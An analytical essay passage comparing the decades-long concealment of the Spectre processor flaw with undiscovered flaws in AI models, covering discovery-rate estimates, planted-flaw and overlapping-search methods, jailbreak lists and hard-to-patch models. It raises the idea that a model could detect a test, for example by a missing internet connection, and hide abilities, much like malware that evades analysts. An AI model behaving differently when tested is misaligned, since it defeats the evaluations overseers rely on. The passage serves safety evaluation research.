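Security researchers had some chance of finding Spectre. But, as Schneier said later, people with the right skills were busy with ordinary software, and practical attacks on the cache were only just appearing. If the chance of finding it had been the same every year, a delay of 21½ years would suggest a rough estimate of 5 percent a year, or about one in three over the nine years to the end of 2004. The true chance over those nine years was probably lower, because most of the useful techniques came later.

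A single discovery after 21½ years gives only a very imprecise estimate of the yearly chance of discovery. The 95 percent interval runs from 0.1 to 16 percent a year, or from 1 to almost 80 percent over nine years. The case for a figure near 0.1 percent a year rests mostly on what people were examining at the time, and nobody had published a test of whether a cancelled load could reveal a secret. Someone in 2004 could have checked the literature for such a test without knowing that the flaw existed.

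### Frontier models in 2026

No single value of d fits the most capable models of 2026. For a weakness that an ordinary prompt can expose in one reply, d may well be close to 0.9. Williams-King and colleagues note that bloggers keep lists of working jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safety training) and that one model can automatically write attack prompts for another. With so many people trying, such a weakness is unlikely to stay hidden for long.

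The figure must be much lower for behaviour that appears only after a certain kind of fine-tuning, or that leaves nothing odd in the text. In the fine-tuning experiments of 2026, the standard eight questions showed no misalignment in models that had become measurably more discriminatory. Nicholas Carlini, who studies attacks on machine learning, argues in the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* that models can look well behaved in natural use, but people want them to behave well in the worst case. Millions of ordinary conversations are a poor way to find failures that need an unusual input, although they are a good way to find everyday ones.

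Testers can estimate d by planting flaws. For example, one group trains a model to have 20 hidden behaviours, and a second group looks for them without knowing what they are. If the second group finds 15, its search has a d of about 0.75 for flaws like those. The estimate may not hold for kinds of flaws that nobody has thought of, since nobody can plant them.

Another method compares two independent searches of the same system. Suppose each team finds 20 flaws and 10 of them are the same. Each team has found half of what the other found, which suggests that d is about 0.5 and that there are about 40 flaws in total. Together the teams have found 30, so about 10 remain. If the teams share a blind spot, though, their lists will overlap more and the estimate of remaining flaws will be too low. For example, two teams looking for leaks in encryption code in 2004 might have found nearly the same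 flaws and missed Spectre.

The formula also assumes that the search really found nothing. *On Seeing Through and Unseeing* quotes an analysis of the Challenger disaster, which describes how officials treated earlier successful flights as evidence of safety, although the rubber seals had come back eroded and nobody understood why. The erosion was a warning even though those flights succeeded, and so was the unidentified state that survived Ge and colleagues' flushes in 2016. An unexplained result in a model's evaluation should likewise count against a clean record, even if it caused no harm.

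### Differences between processors and models

Spectre variant 1 was predictable in principle because engineers had designed the processor's parts and documented some of them. Nobody can similarly predict a flaw from a trained model's weights. According to *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023), weaknesses in AI systems generally come from complex interactions between the training data and the training algorithm, and are often hard to predict before training is complete. Developers have much less to check before a model exists than a chip maker, who can check a design before manufacture.

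Trained models are harder than processors to understand from their design, but they are easier to experiment on, at least when the weights are available. Anyone who downloads a model can read every weight, record its internal activity and change parts of it to see what happens. Horn had to work out Intel's branch predictor from the outside by timing his own programs.

Far more people probe models than ever probed processors. In 2004 only a few specialists could have written the code for a cache attack, whereas anyone who can type can try a jailbreak. Of all the differences, this is the best reason to expect shorter delays in finding flaws. It applies mainly to flaws that show up in conversation, because few users can fine-tune a large model or inspect its weights.

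Developers also replace models within months, so a flaw in one model is unlikely to remain in use undiscovered for twenty years. But replacement also leaves less time to find the flaw. If researchers have a 5 percent chance of finding it each month, they will find it with probability 0.71 in two years but only 0.26 in six months. Whether the new model has the same flaw depends on how much it has in common with the old one. Williams-King and colleagues cite attacks that worked on models with a wide range of designs, which suggests that some weaknesses come from shared methods or data. Such weaknesses can pass from one model to the next, much as Spectre passed from one generation of processors to the next.

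Operating systems could fix Meltdown without any change to the chip, but to repair a model, developers may have to retrain it, which can be expensive and can make it worse at ordinary tasks. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* warns that a repair may not be possible at all. Organisations that fine-tune their own copies may each have a different version of the problem. Intel could not recall twenty years of processors, but a developer can withdraw a model in a day if it runs only on the developer's own computers.

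The most serious difference is that a processor flaw does nothing until an attacker uses it, while a model that can run commands or use a web browser may use an unexamined ability during an ordinary task. A model may also behave differently during a test, whereas a processor speculates the same way whether a tester or an attacker is timing it. Williams-King and colleagues compare such a model with malware that stays inactive when it detects an analyst's virtual machine. They suggest that a model could recognise a test from clues such as a missing internet connection.

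Concealment of this kind would make a clean test result even less informative. But a company can record every command a model runs, so an ability that the model uses may show up in the logs. Testers don't have this advantage with Spectre, which can read memory for years without leaving an entry in any log.

Rohlf adds that a software vulnerability is an error its owners want to remove, whereas an unplanned ability in a model is often useful and applies to many tasks. A developer who discovered such an ability might therefore advertise it.

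### The case against drawing a lesson

People study Spectre because the flaw stayed hidden for so long. If only one in a thousand features assumed to be safe had hidden a serious leak for two decades, that one would still be famous. Calculating how often this happens would require counting the features that researchers examined closely and found sound, but researchers rarely publish those results. Memory adds to the distortion because people remember the warnings that came true and soon forget the rest.

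Given this objection, the processor case cannot support claims about how often models have undiscovered abilities or how long those abilities stay hidden. Gruss assumed in 2016 that chip makers would have found a hole as glaring as Meltdown. He was wrong, which shows that this kind of reasoning can fail for a widely used product, but one counterexample does not show that it usually fails.

The known harm from Spectre also seems small. In 2021 the security researcher Julien Voisin found working Spectre exploits on VirusTotal, a website that scans suspicious files people upload. One of them could read the Linux file that holds users' scrambled passwords, known as password hashes. The Record's *First Fully Weaponized Spectre Exploit Discovered Online* traces the exploits to a commercial kit for authorised break-in tests, whose maker had advertised a Spectre module in February 2018. Pirated copies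 of the kit had circulated since at least October 2020. The Record found no evidence that anyone had used the exploit in a real attack.

Researchers continue to find new versions of Spectre. One research demonstration from 2026 can extract a Linux password hash and leaks about 5.7 KB per second on a recent Intel design, according to TechRadar's *Notorious Spectre CPU vulnerability returns targeting JIT engines*. Another demonstration, described in Digital Trends' *MIT researchers found a new Spectre attack*, reads about five bytes per second and found the password file in five of ten attempts. Intel paid a reward to the researchers who found the second attack but plans no further defence, because it thinks a real attack would depend on too many conditions.

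SecurityWeek says the impact has been small because an attacker must already be able to run code on the target's processor. Someone who can do that often has easier ways to steal data. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* found that intruders who exploited applications on its platform in the second half of 2025 mainly used known software flaws, and that other intruders guessed weak passwords. Spectre is most worrying on cloud platforms like this one, because their business is running strangers' code.

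The absence of reported attacks, like any search that finds nothing, is evidence only to the extent that someone would have noticed an attack. Google and Amazon told Hertogh and colleagues that their monitoring had not detected any of the team's attempts, even though both companies knew about the research in advance. A capable attacker could therefore have used such a method in secret. Widespread criminal use would be harder to hide, since stolen passwords and keys eventually turn up. Criminals have also had little reason to choose a slow and difficult attack over guessing passwords.

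The same reasoning suggests asking what an undiscovered ability in a model would let someone do that they couldn't already do more easily. It might add very little, as Spectre seems to have done for most criminals. But the processor case gives no reason to expect this, because an ability in a model might not be slow or require an attacker.
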